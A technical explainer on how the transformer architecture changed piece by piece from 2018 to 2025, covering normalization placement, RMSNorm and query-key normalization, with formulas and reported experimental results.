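# Piecemeal changes to the transformer architecture, 2018 to 2025, and the odds of sudden jumps in AI capability

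## The 2017 transformer and the parts that were later replaced

The transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences, mainly text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model since has used some version of it. A transformer is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters or weights, start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's predictions are good.

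Between 2018 and 2025, language model developers kept the transformer's overall design and replaced its parts one at a time. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) and notes how similar their structures still are. The comparison relies on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka also notes that OpenAI has not published full specifications of its recent GPT models, and the designs of other leading closed models are mostly secret too. The evidence about which parts changed therefore comes largely from open-weight models.

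The original transformer had an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Many later language models have only the decoder (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Removing the encoder also removes the decoder sublayer that used its output, which leaves two sublayers in each layer, attention and a feed-forward network. The sizes below are for the smaller 2017 model, which had six encoder layers, six decoder layers and 65 million parameters in total.

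### One token through one layer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. The 2017 English-German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 of them. For each vocabulary entry the model holds a row of $d = 512$ learned numbers in a table $E$, the embedding matrix. If $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, the vector that enters the first layer is

$$x_t = \sqrt{d}\,E[w_t] + p_t$$

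where $E[w_t]$ is the token's row in the table and $p_t$ is a fixed vector that encodes the position. Its entries come in pairs,

$$p_{t,2i} = \sin\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right), \qquad p_{t,2i+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{t}{10000^{2i/d}}\right)$$

with $i$ running from 0 to 255. The first pair completes a cycle about every six positions and the last takes tens of thousands. The model needs some such signal because attention on its own takes no account of order: shuffle the vectors it draws on and their weighted sum comes out the same. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that sines and cosines would make relative distances easy to learn. They also tried learned position vectors in their place, perhaps the first component swap in the transformer's history, and it made almost no difference. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, went from 25.8 to 25.7.

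From here on, each token has a running vector of 512 numbers. Every sublayer adds its output to this vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream.

The attention sublayer comes first, and it is the only place where information passes from one token to another. It consists of eight attention heads working in parallel. In each head, three learned matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, all of size 512 by 64, turn every token's $x_t$ into a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as $K$ and the values as $V$. The head then computes

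$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k = 64$ is the length of a key and $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns exchanged. Row $t$ of $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot products of token $t$'s query with every token's key. Each is a score for how much token $t$ should draw on that other token. The softmax function turns a row of scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive weights that sum to one, by replacing each $z_s$ with $e^{z_s}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ gives the average of the value vectors under those weights.

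In causal masking, the decoder sets the score of every token after position $t$ to minus infinity. This makes the weights of those tokens zero, so no token can draw on text that follows it. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k = 64$, so without the division, scores above 8 or below −8 would be common. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores push the softmax into a region where its slope is close to zero, which leaves very little training signal.

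The sublayer joins the eight results for each token end to end, which gives 512 numbers again, and multiplies them by a further learned matrix $W^O$:

$$a_t = [\,\mathrm{head}_{1,t};\ \dots;\ \mathrm{head}_{8,t}\,]\,W^O$$

Here $\mathrm{head}_{j,t}$ is the output of head $j$ for token $t$. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding each result to the residual stream independently. Several small heads take about as much computation as one large one. In the 2017 tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads did slightly worse than 8.

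The model now adds the result to the residual stream and normalizes the sum:

$$y_t = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_t + a_t), \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta$$

The second formula follows *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022). In it, $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the entries of the vector $z$. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift the result, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range no matter how many layers the network has.

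The feed-forward sublayer then works on each token separately, with the same weights for all of them:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(y_t) = \max(0,\ y_t W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2, \qquad x_t' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(y_t + \mathrm{FFN}(y_t))$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector from 512 to 2,048 numbers, the maximum sets every negative number to zero, and $W_2$ brings the vector back to 512. The vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets. This step has about 2.1 million weights per layer, twice as many as the four attention matrices combined.

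The output $x_t'$ is the next layer's $x_t$, and the whole procedure repeats with new weights. After the last layer the model compares the final vector with every row of the embedding table,

$$P(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(x_t E^{\top})$$

and the result is a probability for each entry in the vocabulary.

### Training, generation and the cost of moving data

During training, the full text is already available, so causal masking lets the model process all positions of a passage at once and predict the next token at each one. The training software can check each prediction against the actual next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. An optimizer, usually Adam, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

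*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), estimates how much arithmetic a transformer requires. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes 4 more, so training takes 6. These figures exclude the arithmetic for attention's scores and weighted averages, which grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with typical proportions and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, attention's share becomes the larger part of training arithmetic only beyond about 64,000 tokens.

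During generation, unlike in training, the model produces one token, appends it to the text and runs again to produce the next. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for each new token. Before generation, the model reads the user's prompt in a phase that resembles training. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe this phase as parallel and often limited by arithmetic, and generation as sequential and limited by memory.

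The reason is the hardware. A GPU, the type of chip on which most developers train and run these models, keeps the weights in a large memory that is slow compared with its arithmetic units. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, lists NVIDIA's H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. The chip therefore has to perform nearly 300 operations for every byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so generating text for one user requires only about one operation per byte, which leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time.

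Processing about 300 tokens together closes the gap for the weight matrices, since each loaded weight is then used for all of them. Training normally does this, and a company with many users can batch their requests. Batching does not help with the KV cache because each conversation has its own. Attention during generation therefore stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Hardware progress has not closed the gap either. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

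A change to the transformer can thus be worth making because it reduces arithmetic, reduces the data the chip has to move, or improves predictions with the same amount of both.

### Seven changes

The changes that matter most for the years 2018 to 2025 each replace one piece of the layer above.

- Pre-norm normalizes the input of a sublayer instead of the sum after it, which turns $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$ into $x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$.
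- RMSNorm simplifies LayerNorm by dropping the mean $m$ and the offset $\beta$, so that it only divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales it.
- Rotary embeddings drop the added vector $p_t$ and instead rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position.
- SwiGLU gives the feed-forward layer two input matrices in place of one, passes one of the results through a smooth function and multiplies the two together.
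- Grouped-query attention has several heads share one set of keys and values, while each keeps its own queries.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into a shorter vector before storing them.
- FlashAttention computes the attention formula in small blocks inside the GPU's fast on-chip memory and never writes the full table of attention weights to slow memory.

Grouped-query and latent attention shrink the KV cache, so they help mainly during generation. RMSNorm saves a little arithmetic. Pre-norm hardly changes the compute per step, but it makes training more stable, which *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traces to well-behaved gradients (the signals that tell the optimizer how to change each weight) at the start of training. The case for rotary embeddings and SwiGLU rests mostly on better predictions. Raschka notes that developers usually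 narrow a SwiGLU layer so that its extra matrix does not increase the parameter count.

FlashAttention changes only the order in which the network does its computation. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove in *FlashAttention* that their algorithm returns the same output as the standard formula, so a developer can switch it on for a finished model and get the same answers, apart from rounding. The other six changes in this list alter the function the network computes, so a developer who wants one of them has to train a model with it, or at least retrain an existing one.

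FlashAttention does more arithmetic than standard attention because it recomputes some values that the standard method stores. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, a forward and backward pass through attention took 75.2 billion operations with FlashAttention and 66.6 billion without. But FlashAttention moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from slow memory, compared with 40.3 for the standard method, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Measured only by FLOPs, FlashAttention would therefore look slightly worse than the method it improved on.

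### Component changes and architecture replacements

The residual stream lets developers swap these parts freely. Any sublayer will fit if its input and output vectors match the stream's width, and the rest of the network can stay the same. According to Raschka, Meta's Llama models kept GPT-2's token embeddings, causal layers, residual paths, next-token objective and output layer. Even a mixture of experts, which replaces one feed-forward network with many and sends each token through only a few of them, keeps this structure.

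The transformer replaced an entire architecture rather than parts of one. Before 2017 the leading language and translation models were mostly recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read a text in order and compute each internal state from the one before. A passage of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 steps in sequence, even in training, and information from the first word has to persist through all of them to reach the last. Attention links any two positions directly and processes all positions of a known text at once. On English-German translation, the larger 2017 transformer scored 28.4 BLEU. The best earlier system, a combination of several convolutional networks, had scored 26.36 with more than three times the training computation.

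In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure the effects of both component changes and architecture replacements, and ask whether progress in algorithms comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. The answer affects how well past progress predicts the future pace of AI. If progress since 2018 has come mainly from component changes with small gains, a sudden jump in capability well above the past trend may be less likely. But the chance of a jump may instead depend on the next architecture replacement, and a run of component changes gives little evidence about that.

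## Normalizing before each sublayer

GPT-3 and most later language models, as *SpanNorm* (2026) notes, use pre-norm in place of post-norm, the 2017 arrangement. Let $F_l$ be sublayer number $l$, either attention or feed-forward, let $x_l$ be the vector that enters it, and write LN for LayerNorm. The two versions are then

$$\text{post-norm:}\ \ x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big) \qquad\quad \text{pre-norm:}\ \ x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big)$$

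A pre-norm model also normalizes the stream once at the very end, just before it predicts the next token.

Several groups used pre-norm before anyone had a good explanation for it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace it to a 2018 language-modeling paper by Baevski and Auli, who wanted more stable training. In 2019, Child and colleagues used it for sparse transformers, and Wang and colleagues used it for deep translation models, where it began to outperform post-norm as they added layers. The same year, Nguyen and Salazar favored pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation with plenty of training data. Lourie and colleagues consider the matter settled only in 2020, when Xiong, Yang and colleagues published *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*.

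### The gradient's route back

Training computes the gradient of the loss at the output and passes it backward through the network. At each sublayer it multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, which describes how the sublayer's output responds to small changes in its input. With $z_l = x_l + F_l(x_l)$, the Jacobians are

$$\text{post-norm:}\ \ J_{\mathrm{LN}}(z_l)\left(I + \frac{\partial F_l(x_l)}{\partial x_l}\right) \qquad\quad \text{pre-norm:}\ \ I + \frac{\partial F_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))}{\partial x_l}$$

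The identity matrix $I$ passes a gradient on unchanged. In pre-norm it is a separate term, so part of the gradient travels from the last layer to the first without being altered. In post-norm every path goes through $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$, the Jacobian of the normalization. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) prove in *KiteNorm* that this matrix can stretch a gradient by at most the largest entry of $\gamma$ divided by the standard deviation of $z_l$. LayerNorm divides the vector by its standard deviation in the forward pass, and it does roughly the same to the gradient in the backward pass.

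Xiong and colleagues work out the size of this effect at initialization, when the weights are random and $\gamma$ is 1. In post-norm, the vector that enters a feed-forward sublayer comes straight from a normalization, so its squared length is $d$, the width of the stream. The sublayer adds a random vector of squared length $d/2$, because its maximum function removes half of the signal. The sum has squared length $3d/2$, and normalizing it shrinks both the vector and the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82. For layer $l$ of $L$, these factors multiply to

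$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{(L-l)/2}$$

which is 0.36 for the first of 6 layers and less than one ten-thousandth for the first of 48. This is only one term in the full product, and the derivatives of the sublayers themselves can offset it. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) finds that gradients vanish in the post-norm decoder and not in the post-norm encoder.

The need for warm-up comes from the other end of the network. In post-norm, the gradient for the last feed-forward matrix $W_2$ passes through a single normalization, whose input has the same size no matter how many layers come before it. In pre-norm the stream has been growing all the way up. Its squared length after $L$ layers lies between $(1 + L/2)d$ and $(1 + 3L/2)d$, so the final normalization shrinks every gradient by a factor of order $\sqrt{L}$. The resulting bounds on the gradient of the last layer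 are

$$\text{post-norm:}\ \ \mathcal{O}\big(d\sqrt{\ln d}\big) \qquad\quad \text{pre-norm:}\ \ \mathcal{O}\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right)$$

A post-norm model therefore starts training with large gradients near the output and smaller ones near the input, so no single learning rate suits both ends.

The proof simplifies by assuming a single attention head, attention spread evenly over all tokens, and random Gaussian inputs. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured gradients in ordinary translation models with 6 to 14 layers each in the encoder and decoder. Under post-norm, the gradient norm in the last feed-forward sublayer stayed around 1.6 regardless of model depth, while under pre-norm it fell as models got deeper. Within the 6-layer model, gradients grew toward the output under post-norm and were about equal across layers under pre-norm.

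### Warm-up

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step. A warm-up raises it linearly from near zero to its maximum, over 4,000 steps in the 2017 recipe. This keeps the early steps too small for the large gradients near the output to do damage.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on a German-English translation task with about 153,000 sentence pairs. A post-norm model reached a BLEU score of around 34 with the full warm-up and 8.45 without it. A 500-step warm-up gave 31.16 with a maximum learning rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 with a maximum of 0.001, so the result depended heavily on the warm-up length and the maximum learning rate, both of which a developer has to find by trial. Post-norm also needed warm-up under plain gradient descent, which counts against an earlier theory that warm-up merely compensates for a flaw in the Adam optimizer. A small, constant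 learning rate worked to some extent, but training was much slower.

The pre-norm model reached the same score of around 34 with no warm-up at all, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as the post-norm model's fifteenth. The authors then trained BERT, a 12-layer text-understanding model. Post-norm diverged at a learning rate of 0.0003, so they trained it at 0.0001 with 10,000 warm-up steps, while pre-norm ran at 0.0003 without any. Pre-norm reached a validation loss of about 1.69 after 500,000 updates and post-norm after 700,000. (The paper's sentence on this has the two names the other way round, but the 40 percent speed-up it reports for pre-norm fits only this reading.)

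In the translation tests, pre-norm saved time and tuning and produced models of about the same quality as post-norm. *GradInit* (2021) also avoided warm-up, but did so with the original post-norm transformer, by choosing the initial weights more carefully. It notes that post-norm tends to give a better final model when training succeeds.

### Growing activations and idle layers

The drawback of pre-norm is that it doesn't limit the size of the residual stream. At initialization the stream's variance grows in proportion to depth, which is harmless. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through its first 6.3 billion tokens of training and found that the growth became exponential in depth. A few entries of the stream can become so large that they risk overflowing the number format, and the gradients become prone to spikes.

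The growth also weakens the later layers. Each sublayer reads a normalized vector and adds an output of roughly constant size, but the stream it adds to gets longer and longer. *ResiDual* (2023) gives a simple calculation. If all sublayer outputs are independent and equally large, the normalized input changes between sublayer $k$ and the next by a random amount with variance

$$\omega_k^2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}\,\big(\sqrt{k-1}+\sqrt{k}\big)} \approx \frac{1}{k}$$

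in each entry, where the entries themselves have variance 1. The typical change is about half an entry's standard deviation at the fourth sublayer and a tenth at the hundredth. Late sublayers thus receive nearly identical inputs. With the exponential growth that Kim and colleagues measured, the problem should be worse than this.

Experiments on trained models support this. *Mix-LN* (2024) found that most layers after the first in a pre-norm model with 130 million parameters could be removed with negligible loss of performance. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models had higher variance at the last layer, and their individual layers were less useful and more redundant. Sun and colleagues named this problem the "curse of depth" in 2025. Every layer requires computation, even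 if it contributes little.

Some remedies leave the normalization where it is. GPT-2's initialization scaled the output weights of every sublayer by $1/\sqrt{2L}$, which slows the growth. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. *IMU-1* (2026) adopted this factor for a small language model. Other developers added normalizations or moved them.

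### Normalizing the output as well

The main placements differ only in where LN stands in the formula for one sublayer:

| Placement | One sublayer | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$ | 2017 transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | $x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ | GPT-3, Llama |
| Output norm | $x + \mathrm{LN}(F(x))$ | OLMo 2 |
| Sandwich norm, Peri-LN | $x + \mathrm{LN}(F(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

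Sandwich normalization comes from CogView, a 2021 image generator by Ding and colleagues. Like pre-norm, it normalizes each sublayer's input and leaves the stream itself untouched, but it also normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, so no single sublayer can add a huge vector. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use this arrangement. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output. Its developers showed that training became more stable, but Raschka points out that they changed the placement and added normalization of queries and keys in the same comparison, so the effect of the placement alone is unknown.

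Kim and colleagues coined the name Peri-LN for normalizing both before and after each sublayer, and they also normalize the token embeddings before the first layer. They explain that Peri-LN limits the growth of both activations and gradients. In the forward pass, every sublayer adds a vector of about the same variance, so the variance of the stream grows linearly with depth, even late in training. Under pre-norm, the gradient for a feed-forward sublayer's second matrix is proportional to the sublayer's hidden activations $h$, so huge activations produce huge gradients. Peri-LN's output normalization divides this gradient by the size of the sublayer's raw output $a$, which grows with $h$, so the gradient stays bounded.

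To test this, they trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each, with five random seeds and a search over learning rates. Peri-LN had a lower evaluation loss than pre-norm at every size: 3.34 against 3.43 at 400 million parameters, 3.18 against 3.29 at 1.5 billion, and 3.11 against 3.20 at 3.2 billion. At the largest size, Peri-LN averaged 58.6 across five benchmarks, against 56.7 for pre-norm, and its scores varied less from seed to seed. The averages exclude runs that diverged, most of them pre-norm, so the comparison if anything favors pre-norm. An OLMo 2-style model, with normalized outputs, queries and keys, performed about as well as Peri-LN.

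Independent tests have been less favorable. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a sandwich-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters and measured an average of 48.8 percent on twelve benchmarks, against 48.3 for their pre-norm baseline. That gain is more than twice the spread between baseline seeds, but it does not survive a statistical correction for the 19 modifications they tried. Trochelmann and colleagues compared seven methods in a 48-layer model, each at its own best learning rate. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for which lower is better:

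| Method | Best perplexity of three seeds |
|---|---|
| KiteNorm (their own) | 19.08 |
| Pre-norm with LayerNorm Scaling | 19.83 |
| Pre-norm with GPT-2 initialization | 20.24 |
| KEEL, a modified post-norm | 20.32 |
| Sandwich norm | 21.37 |
| Mix-LN | 22.01 |
| Post-norm | 24.81 |

Here normalizing on both sides does clearly worse than pre-norm, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Their models had only 24 or 32 layers, which may explain part of the difference. The baseline may also contribute, because GPT-2's initialization already limits the growth of the residual stream and so leaves less for an output normalization to fix. The evidence for Peri-LN is therefore good at moderate depth but doubtful for deeper models.

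Other designs mix post-norm and pre-norm. Mix-LN uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones, which keeps vanishing gradients and growing activations from building up over the whole depth. HybridNorm (2025) mixes them inside each layer. *SpanNorm* describes it as normalizing the queries, keys and values before attention and applying a post-norm after the attention output is added to the residual stream. Zhao and colleagues implemented it as pre-norm for attention and post-norm for the feed-forward part, and measured 49.0 percent at 1.2 billion parameters. This gain remained after their correction, but the same design diverged at 3 billion.

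### Small models and deep ones

In small models, the case for pre-norm rests more on easier tuning than on lower loss. Lourie and colleagues trained over 1,100 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models with random settings, at sizes of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. As the models got larger, a growing share of pre-norm settings came close to the optimum, while many post-norm runs still ended at a worse value. Pre-norm also improved faster with size over the range they tested. When they extrapolated to larger models, pre-norm stayed ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same minimum loss, but post-norm eventually overtook it if the minimums could differ. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports a near tie in ordinary training and an advantage for post-norm when training starts with a shallow model and adds layers in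 stages.

The methods differ much more clearly in deeper models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Post-norm diverged from 192 layers on. Sandwich norm and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers but got worse at 512, so it raised the depth limit considerably without removing it. DeepNet, a post-norm design that scales up the stream before each addition and starts with smaller weights, was the only standard method that improved at every depth.

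Several groups returned to post-norm in 2026 for this reason. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, propose the KEEL design, in which each sublayer computes

$$x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(\alpha x_l + F_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))\big)$$

with $\alpha$ equal to the number of sublayers $N$. If a sublayer's output is as large as its input, ordinary post-norm multiplies the gradient on the direct path by $1/\sqrt{2}$ each time. With the larger weight on $x_l$, the factor becomes $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}$. Over 96 sublayers these multiply to about 0.995, where ordinary post-norm would leave $2^{-48}$. Chen and Wei trained models with 1,024 sublayers, or 512 transformer layers, and report better results than pre-norm at every depth from 64 sublayers up.

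In the 48-layer comparison, KEEL did slightly worse than pre-norm. Trochelmann and colleagues argue that a good starting point is not enough, because training at a high learning rate soon moves the model away from it. KiteNorm therefore adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance of the stream before normalization exceeds 1. In a Llama-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 14.93, compared with 15.46 for pre-norm at its best learning rate. It also trained stably at a learning rate where pre-norm diverged. This was the largest model they tried, and it is far smaller than the models for which developers chose pre-norm.

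## RMSNorm and the normalization of queries and keys

Developers changed the normalization formula as well as its position, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean. For a vector $z$ with $n$ entries, mean $m$ and variance $v$, the two formulas are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta \qquad\quad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\mathrm{RMS}(z)}, \quad \mathrm{RMS}(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2}$$

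For the vector (9, 1, 3, 3), with every entry of $\gamma$ equal to 1 and $\beta$ equal to 0, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). The mean of the squared entries is 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and returns (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). In general $\mathrm{RMS}(z)^2 = m^2 + v$, where $m$ is the mean and $v$ is the variance (here 16 + 9), so the two methods agree whenever the mean is zero.

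Multiplying the vector by 10 changes neither result. Adding 10 to every entry doesn't change LayerNorm's result, because the mean also rises by 10, but it changes RMSNorm's to (1.33, 0.77, 0.91, 0.91). Like LayerNorm, RMSNorm is therefore invariant to rescaling, but it is not invariant to shifts.

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed RMSNorm on the hypothesis that only invariance to rescaling matters. Rescaling clearly helps training because, if the weights just before a normalization double, its output stays the same and the gradient for those weights halves, which slows their further growth. Subtracting the mean, by contrast, removes only one direction among the hundreds or thousands in a typical vector.

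Their measurements support this. In a recurrent translation model without normalization, the hidden states had an average mean of −1.60 and a standard deviation of 3.04. LayerNorm brought these to −0.51 and 1.51. RMSNorm brought them to −0.73 and 1.50, moving the mean much closer to zero without adjusting it directly. They also started a model with weights centered on 0.2 instead of zero, where subtracting the mean might be expected to help. LayerNorm became very unstable and RMSNorm was more stable, though both did worse than with normal starting weights. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm doesn't seem to affect stability in ordinary transformers. *Spike No More* (2023) derives the same upper bound on gradients for both methods and reports loss spikes in similar places when training models with 350 million parameters.

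### Quality and running time

Zhang and Sennrich tested RMSNorm on translation, reading comprehension, image-caption retrieval and image classification. The table leaves out reading comprehension, where error rates were comparable and RMSNorm took 15.1 percent less time.

| Task | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, recurrent, TensorFlow (BLEU) | 22.6 | 22.4 | 24.7% |
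| Translation, recurrent, Theano (BLEU) | 22.3 | 22.5 | 34.0% |
| Translation, recurrent, PyTorch (BLEU) | 23.2 | 22.9 | 11.0% |
| Translation, transformer (BLEU) | 26.6 | 26.8 | 6.9% |
| Caption retrieval (correct caption ranked first) | 47.9% | 48.7% | 40.8% |
| Image classification (error, lower is better) | 10.49% | 8.83% | 20.5% |

The paper's headline range for savings in running time is 7 to 64 percent, but the upper end comes from a variant that estimates the root mean square from the first 6.25 percent of the entries. Full RMSNorm saved 7 to 41 percent. The smallest figure is the relevant one for transformers because they have fewer normalizations that must run in sequence than recurrent networks do.

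Even 7 percent is surprising for such a small calculation. RMSNorm needs about four operations per number: one to square it, one to add the square to a sum and two to rescale the result. In the 2017 transformer, that comes to about 2,000 operations per token, compared with 4.2 million for a feed-forward sublayer. But the chip must also read each 16-bit number from memory and write the result back, which moves four bytes. At one operation per byte, the time depends almost entirely on moving data, as it does when a model generates text for one user.

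In Zhang and Sennrich's transformer, 1,000 training steps took 248 seconds with LayerNorm, 231 with RMSNorm and 210 with no normalization (though that model failed to learn). LayerNorm therefore took up about 15 percent of the running time. Software that runs each step of the formula separately reads and writes the vector several times, so RMSNorm is faster because it has fewer steps. A fused program, which does the whole calculation in one pass, moves about the same amount of data for either formula, so most of RMSNorm's advantage should disappear. The large differences between software frameworks in the table also suggest that the implementation matters more than the arithmetic.

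Later results fit this explanation. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) dropped the mean subtraction and several bias terms from a large image model, which improved hardware utilization by 3 percent with no loss of quality. In *OLMoE* (2024), RMSNorm cut training throughput by 15 percent compared with a LayerNorm that had no learned scale or offset. *OLMoE* used RMSNorm anyway, because the model performed better with it and the LayerNorm version had many gradient spikes.

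Other groups stopped subtracting the mean at about the same time. Google's T5, a text model from October 2019, used a normalization that only rescales. *Transformers without Tears* (Nguyen and Salazar, 2019), from the same month, proposed ScaleNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by a single learned number.

### Why attention scores grow

Normalizing a sublayer's input does not control everything inside the sublayer. Training can make the matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ larger and larger, which lengthens the queries and keys. The score (often called an attention logit) for a query $q$ and a key $k$ is

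$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If queries and keys both double in length, every score quadruples. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, become 8, 4 and 0, with weights of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. The slope of the first weight with respect to its own score, $a(1-a)$ for a weight $a$, falls from 0.22 to 0.02. At still larger scores the softmax saturates: nearly all the weight goes to one token, and almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys to correct this.

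Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced this failure in small language models by raising the learning rate. They traced the growth in attention scores to longer queries and keys, not to closer alignment between them. Every run whose largest score passed 10,000 diverged. They predicted from the trend in smaller models that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01, and the one they trained did diverge. In another test, they set the maximum score of a 10-million-parameter model directly. The model's loss worsened at a maximum of around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

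But saturation may not be the whole explanation. Wortsman and colleagues saw the same instability when they replaced the softmax with a function that treats each score separately. They suspect the underlying problem is that each score contains the product of two weight matrices, so it grows with the square of their size.

Large attention scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a maximum score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working open-weight model, and further training changed that maximum by no more than 1 percent. The large scores came from a few heads that put most of their attention on tokens such as the first one. Continued growth during training appears to be a better warning sign than a high maximum in a few heads.

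### Normalizing queries and keys

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, divided every query and key by its length before taking the dot product. The score is then

$$s = g\,\frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert} = g\cos\theta$$

which always lies between $-g$ and $g$. The factor $g$ is a learned number. Without it, scores could differ by at most 2, and no token could get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, which is too little to ignore irrelevant words. Henry and colleagues set its starting value to $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is a length that 97.5 percent of the training sequences do not exceed. For $L = 72$ this is about 12.3.

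Henry and colleagues normalized queries and keys to improve translation with little data, by letting attention spread over more words. Their system scored an average of 0.928 BLEU higher than Nguyen and Salazar's on five language pairs. The Galician pair, which had only 10,000 training examples, improved by 2.2 points, almost half of the combined gain. The other four improved by between 0.45 and 0.68 points each. They also replaced ScaleNorm with LayerNorm, so the results do not isolate the effect of normalizing queries and keys.

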